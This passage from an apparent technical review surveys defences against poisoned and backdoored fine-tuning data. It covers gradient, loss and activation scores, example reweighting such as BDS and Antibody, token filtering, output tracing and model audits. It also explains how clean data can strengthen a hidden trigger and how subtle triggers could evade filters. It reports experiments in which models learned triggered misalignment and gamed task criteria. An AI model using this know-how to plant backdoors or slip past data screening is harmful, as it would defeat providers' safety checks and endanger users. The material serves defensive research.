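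The score may not be detecting triggers themselves. The gradient of the output layer is a sum with one term for each token, so a longer or more varied answer can spread the gradient over more directions. The attacks all added the same phrase to the answer, and that extra text could account for some of the separation. If so, GradSentry might flag a legitimate paragraph-long answer in a file of one-word answers, and it might miss a backdoor whose output looks like the customer's other answers.

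The computation takes only 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, or about three to eight minutes for a file of 10,000. But a provider using LoRA couldn't rely on the gradients that training already produces, because F1 was 27% or lower when Zhao and colleagues used gradients from the LoRA matrices instead of the output layer.

### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

GradSentry scores each example before the model has trained on any of the file, so the score doesn't depend on the other examples. But what an example teaches can depend heavily on them. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean examples can turn an apparently harmless set of poisoned examples (ones prepared to teach a hidden behavior) into an effective backdoor.

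In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers, which produced 5,000 examples containing no German. Each prompt included the same user name, which served as the trigger. A fresh copy of the model trained on these examples alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written without the German instruction, in response to prompts without the name. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt included the name, and never when it didn't.

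Longer training doesn't explain the change. Training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps produced no German answers, and using 20 times as many poisoned examples produced at most 4%. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared at 0% and 100%.

The same thing happened with more worrying behavior. In one experiment, the poisoned examples had a system prompt asking the assistant to game the criteria for a task, followed by a response that did so. A model trained on these alone gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions asked under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the same total number of examples were poisoned, the rate was 15.7% under that prompt and 4.5% under an ordinary one.

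An image classifier also learned a backdoor in this way. Clarke and colleagues trained it on 500 handwritten digits that had a small patch and were mislabeled as "7". When they put the patch on kinds of digits that never had it in training, the classifier classified 9.8% of them as 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled, unpatched digits to the training set raised this to 60.5%. The effect therefore doesn't depend on language or on one model learning from another.

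Clarke and colleagues explain it with a simple regression model. When every poisoned example has both the trigger and the same kind of task, the model can't tell which of them goes with the hidden behavior. It mostly attributes the behavior to the task, because the task is a much larger part of the input. Clean examples of the same task show that the task alone doesn't lead to the behavior, which leaves the trigger. For n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the behavior that appears when a prompt has the trigger is

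L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)]

Here q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

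The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions removed the German effect. In the misalignment experiment, general instructions still raised the rate somewhat, to 9.7%, while math problems left it at 6.0%.

For a provider, the most dangerous filler is therefore ordinary data for the customer's own task, which makes up most of a fine-tuning file. A suspicious subset could look safe when tested on its own, so the provider would have to study it within the complete file. Even then, the learning curves might not help. The same model wrote both the German-linked lists and the clean ones, so its loss on the two groups was probably similar from the start, leaving little for a fast-learning filter to detect.

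### Filtering both ends of the curve

A provider that wants to catch both labeling errors and backdoors could flag the examples the model learns slowest and those it learns fastest. But this would also flag some legitimate examples, because difficult or unusual examples are slow to learn and examples that follow a fixed template are quick.

Fixed cut-offs make this worse because they flag examples even in clean files. If the provider flags the slowest 5% and the fastest 1%, a clean file of 10,000 examples produces 600 false alarms. Anti-Backdoor Learning and SEEP both begin by selecting a fixed 1% of examples. GradSentry looks for a gap in the scores instead, so it flags almost nothing in some clean files.

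False alarms are hard to avoid when flagging examples that the model learns unusually fast, since many customers buy fine-tuning to teach a simple, consistent rule. A retailer might want every message with an order number to get a reply in the company's returns format. Order numbers recur in the data and always predict the same kind of answer, so the model should learn the rule quickly, just as it would learn a backdoor trigger. The training curve could show that the model has found a shortcut, but someone would still have to read the examples to judge whether the customer has a good reason for it.

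Harmful examples without a trigger might escape both filters because their loss starts high but falls quickly, which could average out to an ordinary score. Backdoor examples could also get ordinary scores if the trigger is subtle or an attacker slows the learning.

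## Down-weighting suspect examples during training

A filter either keeps an example or removes it. A provider could instead keep the whole file and change how much each example counts:

training loss = Σ weight_i × loss_i

An example with a weight near zero has almost no effect on the model. If the weights can change during training, the provider doesn't have to choose a threshold in advance, and an example that looks suspicious early on can regain its influence later. Changing the weights during training could suit harmful examples without a trigger, because lowering their weights while their loss is still high could stop the loss from falling.

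### Bayesian Data Scheduler

Hu and colleagues call their method the Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS). It trains the model on the safe reference set and the customer's file together. Each step works as follows:

1. Take one batch from the safe set and one from the customer's file.
2. Update the model on both, multiplying the loss on each customer example by its weight.
3. Lower the weights of customer examples whose loss is above the weighted average, and raise the others.

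Every customer example has an adjustable number w, and a softmax function turns these numbers into weights that sum to 1. Leaving out the random noise that the method adds at each step, the rule is

weight_i = exp(w_i) / Σ exp(w_k)

average loss = Σ weight_k × loss_k

change in w_i = step size × weight_i × (average loss − loss_i)

Suppose a file has three examples with equal weights and losses of 0.5, 1 and 3, so the average loss is 1.5. Before multiplying by the step size, the changes in w are +0.33, +0.17 and −0.5. With a step size of 1, the weights would go from a third each to 44%, 37% and 19%. In practice the steps are far smaller.

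The same three losses would now have a weighted average of only 1.16, so the standard gets stricter as weight moves toward the easy examples. If the losses never changed, the single easiest example would eventually have all the weight. Training counteracts this by bringing the losses on most benign examples close to zero, so that they hardly differ. But training on safe answers keeps the loss on a harmful example high, so its weight falls and the model learns less from it, which in turn keeps its loss high.

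The rule measures conflict with the safe data only indirectly. The full derivation takes an example's loss under the model in training and subtracts its loss under a second model fitted only to the customer's file. This would correct for examples that are hard to learn for reasons unrelated to safety. Hu and colleagues assume the second loss is about zero and drop it, so the rule can also down-weight difficult but legitimate examples.

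### Results for the scheduler

The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for 20 epochs, using 1,000 customer examples and 1,000 safe ones. The benign customer data were movie reviews labeled by sentiment. The harmful data came from BeaverTails, a large collection of questions and answers that people have labeled for harm. The table gives harmful scores in percent. Booster is a defense that strengthens the model before the customer's data arrive.

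| Harmful ratio | Plain fine-tuning | Booster | BDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 21.9 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| 15% | 49.3 | 14.2 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 61.7 | 25.5 | 1.3 |
| Average | 33.58 | 10.94 | 1.34 |

BDS was also slightly more accurate on the customer's task, averaging 93.8% compared with 90.4% for plain fine-tuning. With 10% harmful data, its harmful score was 1.1 for news classification, 2.0 for math and 2.3 for open-ended instructions. The score was 1.3 on Gemma 2 and 0.9 on Qwen2. It stayed below 2 with as few as 100 safe examples, and with customer files of up to 10,000 examples.

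The softmax is essential. Hu and colleagues tried two alternatives in which each weight depends only on the example's own loss. Since a loss is never negative, the weights of both benign and harmful examples could only go down. The harmful score rose to about 17 with both alternatives, and one of the two models scored zero on the sentiment test.

The method also seems sensitive to assumptions about the weights. In the main experiments, the researchers made no prior assumption about which values of w are likely. When they assumed a bell curve instead, the harmful score rose to between 20 and 22. They suggest that the curve wrongly constrained the weights, but the cause is unclear, because the score was still 20.1 with the widest curve they tried, which should have constrained the weights very little.

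The paper also reports that the starting value of w has little effect on the harmful score, which stays between 1.1 and 1.5 for values from 0.001 to 10. This is little evidence of robustness, because all the examples start with the same w and only differences between the w's affect the weights. The 0.4-point spread, which is four answers out of 1,000 test prompts, is more useful as a rough guide to chance variation between runs.

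Hu and colleagues report that BDS adds little training time. An epoch took 2.04 minutes, compared with 2.01 for plain fine-tuning, even though each BDS step also includes a batch of safe data.

In another version, a small language model with 125 million parameters predicts each example's weight from its text. After training on the sentiment file, it could assign weights to a news file without further training, and the harmful score was 2.8. When used this way, it is an ordinary text classifier, since it no longer relies on how the model being fine-tuned learns the new examples.

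### How much the safe data contributes

BDS kept the harmful score between 1.2 and 1.6 when 30% to 90% of the file was harmful, and at 1.8 when all of it was. The weights alone can't explain the last result, because they always sum to 1 and the scheduler can only move weight from one harmful example to another in a wholly harmful file. Training on safe answers must account for much of the protection. For this test, Hu and colleagues used 5,000 safe examples instead of 1,000 to make the defense more stable.

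The formula for updating the model supports the same conclusion. Each safe example has a weight of 1, while the weights on all the customer's examples add up to 1. Under the formula as written, 1,000 safe examples would outweigh the entire customer file by 1,000 to 1. The model still learned the customer's task, so the code may well rescale the weights, but the balance between the two datasets matters a lot.

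One of two ablations, which are tests that remove part of a method, ran BDS without the safe data. The harmful score was 77.9 at a harmful ratio of 10% and 78.1 at 30%, much worse than the 33.7 for plain fine-tuning at 10%. This is probably because the plain fine-tuning runs began with a separate round of safety training, whereas BDS does all its safety training during the customer's job. Without the safe data, the model never learned to refuse. The result shows that the example weights need a safe model to work with, but not what they would do on their own for a commercial model that is already aligned.

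The other ablation trained on safe and customer data together without any weights. With 30% harmful data, this gave a harmful score of 11.2, and adding the weights reduced it to 1.2. There is no figure for plain fine-tuning at 30%, but its score was already 61.7 at 20%. Joint training therefore seems to account for about 50 points of the improvement, so a provider could get most of the benefit without identifying any harmful examples. The weights seem to account for only about another 10 points, but they still matter because they removed about nine-tenths of the harmful answers that remained.

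### Antibody

The weights in Antibody, the defense from Nguyen and colleagues, come from a different comparison. They use the score described earlier, the log ratio of the target answer's probability to that of a generic refusal, which is generally lower for harmful examples. The weight is

weight_i = exp(score_i / τ) / Σ exp(score_j / τ)

where the sum runs over the examples in the current batch. The constant τ controls how sharply the weights differ, and the experiments set it to 1. If a batch has three examples with scores of 2, 1 and −3, their weights are 73%, 27% and 0.5%. The model recalculates the scores at every step, so an example's weight depends on the current model and not on a record of earlier losses.

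Because the weights sum to 1 within each batch, Antibody depends on having benign examples in the batch to compare with. If every example in a batch were harmful, the harmful examples would receive the full weight. In a batch of one, the weight is always 1, so the method does nothing. That could easily happen, since Microsoft's automatic setting gives a batch size of one for a file of 500 examples. BDS avoids this problem by comparing each example with the whole file.

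Antibody also makes two changes to the safety training that comes before the customer's job. One makes the model's loss on harmful answers "flat", meaning that a small training step toward those answers reduces the loss very little. To do this, the provider simulates such a step and penalizes the resulting drop in loss. As intended, harmful examples had smaller gradients than benign ones at the start of fine-tuning, whereas their gradients were still large after ordinary safety training. A provider using this technique therefore could not rely on large gradients as a sign of harmful data.

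The other change protects the example weights. If the model drifts toward harmful behavior, it becomes less likely to refuse, and harmful examples gain weight. The provider therefore simulates a small amount of drift and trains the model to keep refusing despite it.

Nguyen and colleagues tested these parts by adding them one at a time. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful and the rest math problems.

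| Version | Harmful score | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training, plain fine-tuning | 23.94 | 10.90 |
| With flat harmful loss | 13.02 | 16.00 |
| With weights as well | 4.44 | 13.83 |
| With refusal training under drift as well | 1.24 | 15.07 |

The weights removed about two-thirds of the harmful answers that were left after the flatness training, but reduced accuracy somewhat. Since each row includes the changes above it, the table doesn't show how well the weights would protect a model with ordinary safety training. A provider that wants to monitor customer jobs without redoing its safety training would need to know this. With the complete procedure, safety training also took 5.8 hours instead of one, and each customer's job took 77% longer than plain fine-tuning.

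The results were similar when the benign data consisted of sentiment or news classification, with harmful scores of 1.48 and 1.24. The score was much worse, at 24.18, for AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions such as a question about why cats rub against people's legs. On the same data, plain fine-tuning scored 39.48, and Lisa, an older method that alternates between safe and customer data, scored 11.44. The AlpacaEval figures come from a single run, while the others are averages of three.

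The AlpacaEval job's longer training, 100 epochs instead of 20, probably isn't the explanation, because Antibody kept the harmful score below 10 on math even after 100 epochs. The score's possible bias against long answers could be part of it. Suppose a harmless answer has 300 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each, and a harmful one has 50 tokens with a probability of 0.3 each. Their log probabilities are −107 and −60. If the log probability of a refusal is −30 for the harmless question and −5 for the harmful one, the scores are −77 and −55. The harmful example would then get nearly all the weight, even though the model is much more likely to refuse it. Dividing by the number of tokens might help, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report testing this.

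Another possible cause is that some of the open-ended instructions themselves weakened refusals, no matter how the harmful examples were weighted. Lisa's better score fits this explanation, because Lisa keeps training on safe answers during the customer's fine-tuning job and Antibody doesn't.

Antibody is also less effective at high learning rates. The harmful score began to rise sharply when the learning rate reached ten times the default, so a provider using the method would need to limit customers' control over it.

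### SEAL and TOSS

Some related methods use a similar signal to choose the data before the final training run. *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate ranking model by solving two nested problems. The inner problem is to train the language model on the customer's examples, giving more weight to those with a high rank. The outer problem is to adjust the ranks so the resulting model does well on safe data. The provider then discards the lowest-ranked examples and trains on the rest.

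SEAL therefore ranks an example by how training on it affects safety rather than by how hard it is to learn. In principle, this could catch examples that degrade safety even if their loss is ordinary. But as Nguyen and colleagues point out, the provider has to train a new ranking model for every customer's file and choose in advance what share of the file to discard.

Shen and colleagues measure success by win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a comparison model's. SEAL's win rate was 8.5% higher than random selection's on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 9.7% higher on Merlinite-7B.

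Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, apply the idea to single tokens. Their method, TOSS, trains two reference models before the customer's job. One learns from harmful answers and the other from good examples of the customer's kind of task. Each token in the customer's file then gets a score:

score = loss under the task model − loss under the harmful model

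If the harmful model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the task model gives it 0.05, the losses are 0.69 and 3.00, and the score is the difference, 2.3. If both models give the token the same probability, the score is 0. TOSS ranks all the tokens in the file together and leaves the highest-scoring 10% out of the training loss. The model still reads those tokens as context for later ones, but it doesn't learn to produce them.

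The scores compare an example's loss under two models, one trained on harmful data and one on useful data, rather than using the learning curve of the customer's own job. A rare technical term may be unlikely under both models. Plain loss can't correct for this, but subtracting one model's loss from the other's cancels out the shared difficulty.

Before designing TOSS, Li and colleagues confirmed that the first few tokens of an answer shift the most toward unsafe behavior, but they also found large shifts later in the answer. Ignoring the first five tokens of every answer improved safety but hurt performance on the customer's task. An extended version, TOSS-Pro, finds the customer examples with the highest-scoring tokens, adds them to the harmful model's training data and repeats the scoring.

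The test file contained 90,000 ordinary instructions and 22,000 harmful conversations. The table gives win rates in percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct against the same model after plain fine-tuning, with GPT-4o as the judge. A score of 50 means no difference. Anthropic HH and HEx-PHI are sets of prompts for testing safety.

| Method | Anthropic HH | HEx-PHI | Customer's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring random tokens | 52.5 | 65.0 | 48.0 |
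| SEAL | 58.2 | 68.8 | 57.4 |
| TOSS | 88.8 | 87.5 | 68.4 |
| TOSS-Pro | 88.9 | 93.8 | 68.9 |

TOSS did much better than SEAL, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to SEAL. SEAL discarded 10% of the examples, or about 11,200, and the file contained 22,000 harmful ones, so even a perfect ranking would have left about half of them in. TOSS discarded 10% of the tokens, which might cover much more of the harmful material if harmful answers were shorter than ordinary ones. A version of TOSS that discarded whole examples did substantially worse than the original, and the 10% cap on examples could explain part of that gap too.

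The result for random tokens is also a reason to be cautious about win rates. Ignoring a random tenth of the tokens shouldn't make a model safer, yet the model trained this way won 65% of the HEx-PHI comparisons, almost as many as SEAL. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, random removal had a win rate of 49.2% on the same prompts, so it made almost no difference. TOSS won 69.9% there, a real improvement but a smaller one than on Llama 3.

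TOSS also had training data that a provider might not have. Its harmful model was trained on the same kind of Anthropic red-teaming conversations that made up the harmful part of the customer's file, and its task model was trained on a collection closely related to the benign part. The experiment shows that the score works when the provider has good samples of both kinds of data. It gives less reason to expect the same accuracy on an unfamiliar customer task or a new type of harm.

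### Harmful scores as evidence of detection

A low harmful score shows that the finished model usually refuses harmful requests, but not that the right examples were down-weighted. The distinction matters to a provider that wants to know which customers to investigate, and to customers whose data might lose influence without their knowledge.

Hu and colleagues provide some direct evidence by plotting the final weights for files that are 20% to 90% harmful. In these plots, nearly all the harmful examples have low weights and most of the benign ones have high weights. Nguyen and colleagues show a similar separation in their scores, including for 100 harmful examples from a different dataset. But neither group reports AUC, precision or recall. "Most" benign examples could mean 99% or 70%, a difference that would matter a great deal to a provider.

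The benign data also made the task easier than it would often be in practice. In the sentiment files, benign examples ask whether a review is positive or negative and have one-word answers, while harmful examples are open questions answered in full sentences. Almost any measure that responds to format, length or topic would separate the two. The version of BDS that learned weights on sentiment data and applied them to news could also have relied on these differences, because news classification has one-word answers too.

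Open-ended instructions are a harder test, and the two methods' results differ there. BDS scored 2.3 with 10% harmful data and Antibody scored 24.18 with 20%, although plain fine-tuning scored about 40 in both studies. BDS may have better weights, but it also trains on safe answers throughout, which alone removed most of the harm in the sentiment experiment. Nobody has reported results for an unweighted version of BDS on open-ended instructions, which would show how much the weights add.

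Overlapping data could also have helped BDS. Nguyen and colleagues found that the BeaverTails files used in earlier work shared examples between the safe set, the attack and the final test, so they built three separate sets. Hu and colleagues largely followed the earlier setup. If a harmful question in the customer's file also appears in the safe set with a refusal, the two examples directly contradict each other, which keeps the loss on the harmful answer high. Overlap between the safe set and the test questions would lower the harmful score regardless of how BDS weighted the examples. Overlap probably isn't the whole explanation, since BDS also kept the harmful score below 2 when the harmful examples came from other datasets.

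The comparisons with filters are limited evidence for BDS because the filters performed poorly. In the sentiment experiment with 10% harmful data, removing examples that a language model judged harmful gave a harmful score of 35.2, compared with 1.2 for BDS. Fine-tuning without any filter scored 33.7, so the judge apparently did not help. Another baseline, which selected customer examples that resembled the safe set, scored 56.1. The safe set consists of harmful questions with safe answers, so this method may have favored harmful questions because of their topic. It would be more informative to compare BDS with a competent content filter, with the same safe data added to training.

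Accuracy on the customer's task can't reveal the false-positive rate either. When 90% of the file was harmful, BDS had only 100 benign reviews to learn from, and its accuracy was 92.9%. With 1,000 benign reviews and nothing harmful, it was 93.8%. A scheduler that wrongly suppressed 900 of 1,000 legitimate reviews might therefore lose less than one percentage point of accuracy, because sentiment classification is so easy for these models.

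Excessive refusal can also lower a harmful score. Hu and colleagues tested a BDS model on XSTest, which includes safe questions that sound dangerous. The model fully refused 21.2% of those safe questions, including one about how to poison a character in a video game. The researchers attribute the refusals to limits of the base model, but they give no refusal rate for the same model without BDS, so how much BDS contributed is unknown.

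## Signals from weight updates, activations and the finished model

A learning curve shows how quickly the model learns an example, but not what else changes in the model as a result, so it can miss examples that degrade safety. For instance, the loss on a long, obliging answer about family dinners can start at an ordinary level and fall at an ordinary rate, even though each training step on that answer also makes the model slightly more willing to help with a burglary.

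A more compact version of Ren and Sutherland's formula shows what the curve leaves out. After one small step on example z, with learning rate η, the loss on another example z′ falls by approximately

fall in loss on z′ ≈ η × (gradient of z · gradient of z′)

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two gradients and adding the results. If z′ is z, the right-hand side becomes η times the squared length of the gradient. How fast the model learns an example therefore depends on the length of its gradient, while the side effect on a harmful answer also depends on the gradient's direction.

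Suppose a model has only two weights and the gradient of the loss on a harmful answer is (1, 0). One customer example has the gradient (0.6, 0.8) and another has (−0.6, 0.8). Both gradients have length 1, so the model learns the two examples equally fast. But with learning rate η, a step on the first example lowers the loss on the harmful answer by 0.6η, while a step on the second raises it by the same amount.

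### Matching gradients

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What’s in Your “Safe” Data?*, used this formula to rank benign examples by how much damage they would do. They took ten questions about illegal activities, paired each with a harmful answer and a safe one, and averaged the gradients of each set. The score is

score = (example's gradient · average harmful gradient) − (example's gradient · average safe gradient)

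They computed gradients on only the first ten tokens of each answer. They also rescaled the gradients, because the raw ones favored short answers.

To test the ranking, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-scoring examples from Alpaca, after removing anything openly harmful. The model then gave fully harmful answers to 66.5% of 520 harmful requests, as judged by GPT-3.5. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave nearly the same rate, 65.8%, while training on 100 random Alpaca examples gave 13.0%. When the examples came from Dolly instead, the selected ones gave 53.3% and random ones 8.2%.

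The safe answers were essential to the ranking. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by similarity to the harmful gradient alone, the 100 lowest-scoring examples did slightly more damage than the 100 highest (53.1% against 46.6%). When the ranking also used the safe answers as a reference point, the figure for the lowest-scoring examples was only 3.8%.

### Scoring activations

Gradients take a lot of computation, and a provider can make a similar comparison using activations, the intermediate values inside the model as it processes a text. He and colleagues also ranked examples by how closely their activations resembled those of harmful examples. This worked slightly better than gradients on Alpaca (71.0%) but much worse on Dolly (31.8%).

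Two later methods use a more careful choice of layer. One is LARF, introduced by Li, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*. They strengthen or weaken one layer at a time by 10% or 20% and count how many borderline but harmless requests the model refuses. The layer with the biggest effect on refusals was the 13th in Llama 3 and the 18th in Qwen2.5. LARF then scores each customer example by how much more its activations at that layer resemble those of harmful answers than those of refusals. Scoring the Alpaca dataset with Llama 3.1 took about half an hour and 18.4 gigabytes of GPU memory.

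DataShield, from Zhang and colleagues, looks for the model's tendency to comply. It uses 100 harmful prompts, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and subtracts the average activations of the refusals from those of the harmful answers. The result is a compliance direction. The score is

score = (average activation over the target answer − activation at the end of the prompt) · compliance direction

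Ideally, the second term would come from the model's own answer to each prompt, but generating all those answers takes too long, so the end of the prompt serves as a substitute.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on the 1,000 Dolly examples with the highest scores. Its harmful score on DirectHarm4, a set of requests that fine-tuned models often fail to refuse, rose from 12.8% to 91.0%. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples instead lowered it to 2.0%, so the model ended up safer than before fine-tuning, or perhaps just more inclined to refuse. LARF also separated the extremes well, with harmful scores of 81.5% for its highest-scoring examples and 9.5% for its lowest-scoring ones.

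### SQSD and the drift of the weights

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) returned to using gradients, but first tracked how the model's weights move during ordinary fine-tuning. They trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and called the resulting change in its weights the danger direction. They gave another copy further safety training to get a safety direction.

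While Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. A reward model that rates the safety of text scored the model's answers. Their average rating fell only from about 5 to 4 during the early, fast part of the drift, then dropped below 1 after the drift had slowed. This resembles the Panacea experiment, where the loss on harmful answers fell long before the model's behavior changed. In principle, a provider could detect a problem in the weights before it appears in the answers.

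Their method, SQSD, scores each example by the direction in which a single training step would move the weights:

SQSD = Σ [(u_m · d_m) − (u_m · s_m)]

The sum runs over the model's weight matrices. For matrix m, u_m is the change that one training step on the example would cause, and d_m and s_m are the danger and safety directions. All three are rescaled to length 1, because otherwise short answers again get high scores.

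Wang and colleagues took five groups of 1,000 examples, from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and fine-tuned a separate model on each. If the ranking is good, the harmful score should fall steadily from one group to the next. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on Dolly, in percent.

| Ranking method | Highest risk | 2nd group | 3rd group | 4th group | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
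| SQSD | 71.27 | 29.45 | 10.18 | 7.27 | 2.55 |
| LARF | 84.18 | 70.91 | 12.73 | 18.91 | 1.09 |
| Gradient matching | 3.45 | 28.91 | 38.73 | 22.36 | 15.64 |
| Reward model | 59.82 | 14.91 | 4.55 | 13.82 | 5.45 |

SQSD ranked the data correctly in 10 of 12 tests across three models, two datasets and two versions of the danger direction. No other method did so more than once in six tests. Scores computed with the 8-billion-parameter model also ranked the data correctly for a 32-billion-parameter model, so a provider might not need to run SQSD on its largest models.

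The reward model performs surprisingly well, given that it uses only the text of the examples. On average, its highest-risk group had a harmful score 43.8 points above that of its lowest-risk group. For SQSD, the gap was 55.3 points when the danger direction came from BeaverTails, but only 44.5 when it came from another harmful dataset, Aegis. The text of an example may therefore reveal more about its effect on safety than these studies usually assume, at least at the extremes.

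The older methods also did worse here than in the papers that introduced them. Gradient matching ranked some of the least damaging data highest for Qwen3-8B, and LARF didn't separate the groups at all on Llama-2-7B-Chat. SQSD depends on gradients from a version of the model whose safety is already close to changing. With a less suitable version, the gap between its top and bottom groups on Dolly fell from 68.7 to 37.3 points. I expect SQSD to need retuning for each new base model too.

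### What filtering leaves behind

Fine-tuning on the worst 1,000 examples shows that a ranking works, but a provider would want to remove those examples and train on the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested this by sampling 10,000 examples from each dataset and removing the 20% with the highest scores. The table shows harmful scores on DirectHarm4, in percent.

| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | No filter | LARF | DataShield |
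|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75 | 23.75 | 15.00 | 14.25 |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75 | 79.00 | 62.50 | 60.00 |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.00 | 61.75 | 39.50 | 32.50 |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.00 | 80.50 | 50.25 | 47.00 |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.50 | 61.75 | 34.75 | 26.75 |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.50 | 78.50 | 52.25 | 51.25 |

DataShield made the fine-tuned model safer in all six cases, but in five of them the model was still far less safe than the original. Llama 3 still answered 60% of the harmful requests after DataShield removed a fifth of the Dolly data. The unfiltered figure for Qwen2.5 on Dolly may be a copying error, since the paper gives the same three test results for Llama 3 after a different filter.

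The drift that Wang and colleagues observed may explain why filtering is not enough. If many examples each push the weights slightly in the same direction, removing the worst fifth slows the drift without stopping it. In their experiments, training on more Alpaca data produced more drift and lower safety.

Removing more data doesn't necessarily make a model safer. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) filtered Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 training examples, by comparing each example's gradient with those of unsafe answers. They then attacked the fine-tuned models with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model comply. For a small Llama model, the attack succeeded 38.0% of the time without filtering, 30.3% after removing 20% of the data and 39.0% after removing 40%.

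One likely reason is that the filter also removes useful safety data. It discarded about 40% of the examples in two subsets that contain refusals of harmful requests, perhaps because it compares examples only with unsafe answers. Even so, removing 20% worked better than having a language model judge the text, which left the success rate at 39.0%.

The gains can also be small on specialized data. When Li and colleagues applied LARF to Llama 3's training data for coding, the harmful score was 22.0%, compared with 28.0% for a random baseline. For medical questions it was 28.8% compared with 29.3%, and for math 18.0% compared with 18.8%.

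None of these results includes a false-positive rate in the usual sense, because the examples aren't labelled by whether they degrade safety. Researchers can therefore judge a ranking only by training models on different parts of it. A fixed cut-off, such as removing the top 20%, deletes that share of the file even if nothing in it degrades safety.

### Tracing a bad output to its source

A provider that has a harmful answer from a customer's model can look for the training examples that led to it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, do this with a method called RepT (representation gradient tracing), which gives every training example a two-part signature. The first part is the model's activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarizes the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the answer, which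 indicates how that activation would have to change to produce the answer. RepT computes the same signature for the harmful answer and ranks the training examples by how similar their signatures are to it.

In the main test, the training file had 4,750 ordinary instructions and 250 harmful examples. Of the 250 examples that RepT ranked highest, 96.6% to 99.2% were harmful, depending on the model. Recall was the same. RepT wrongly flagged about two to nine of the 4,750 ordinary examples, a false-positive rate below 0.2%. It found backdoor examples with at least 99.7% precision.

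Those figures come from favorable conditions. The bad outputs answered requests from the same collection as the harmful training examples, while the ordinary examples came from Alpaca, so similarity of topic would help a lot in telling the two apart. Li and colleagues also knew how many examples to flag. But the older gradient methods had the same advantages and found fewer than a third of the harmful examples.

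The method is fairly quick for an investigation, taking 22 minutes with a 7-billion-parameter model and about five hours with a 70-billion-parameter one. It can also highlight the words in a training example that contributed most to the output.

When a customer uploads a file, though, there is no bad output to trace yet. A provider could use stock examples of harmful answers instead, but these wouldn't contain an unknown backdoor trigger and might not resemble the harm the file will cause.

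Reddy and colleagues tested a harder case called emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of harmful answers from the misaligned models. The insecure examples matched more closely, with an AUC of 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model.

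With gradients from the original models instead, the AUCs fell to 0.431 and 0.552, about as good as guessing. The link between insecure code and unrelated harm became visible only after training had caused the damage, and a provider screening this data at upload would have only the original model.

### Auditing the finished model

A provider can also examine the whole job after training ends. The auditing agent from Egler and colleagues, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, does this. It reads the training file, can question both the original and fine-tuned models, and scores risk from 0 to 10. The table shows how many audits of malicious jobs it flagged at three false-positive rates.

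| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Reading training examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Both, plus a safety test tailored to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| As above, plus a summary of the whole file | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| As above, plus running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the models is nearly useless without the fine-tuning data, because the agent doesn't know what to ask. After reading the file, the agent can work out a trigger or cipher and use it to question the model. The summary also helped the agent find a few harmful examples in a mostly benign file.

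Detection rates measured at low false-positive rates are unstable. Adding one tool raised detection from 4.2% to 56.2% at a 1% false-positive rate but hardly changed it at 5%. Each result is based on 100 audits of only five benign models, so one or two high scores on a benign job can move the threshold enough to change the detection rate. A provider would need many more benign jobs to estimate its real false-positive rate.

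Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri, for example, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were rarely coherent or useful. The agent had found real damage to the model's safety, but the customer had done nothing malicious.

Repeating the audit made the result more reliable. A lead auditor that reviewed ten separate audits, all using only the data and the models, caught 49.4% of malicious jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. This method takes more than ten times as much work as a single audit.

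### Activations and weights of the finished model

Other audits measure the model's internals instead of conversing with it. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) runs the same 10 to 30 prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and subtracts one set of activations from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations into separate features, then helps remove differences that reflect only writing style. The score is the squared size of the remaining difference.

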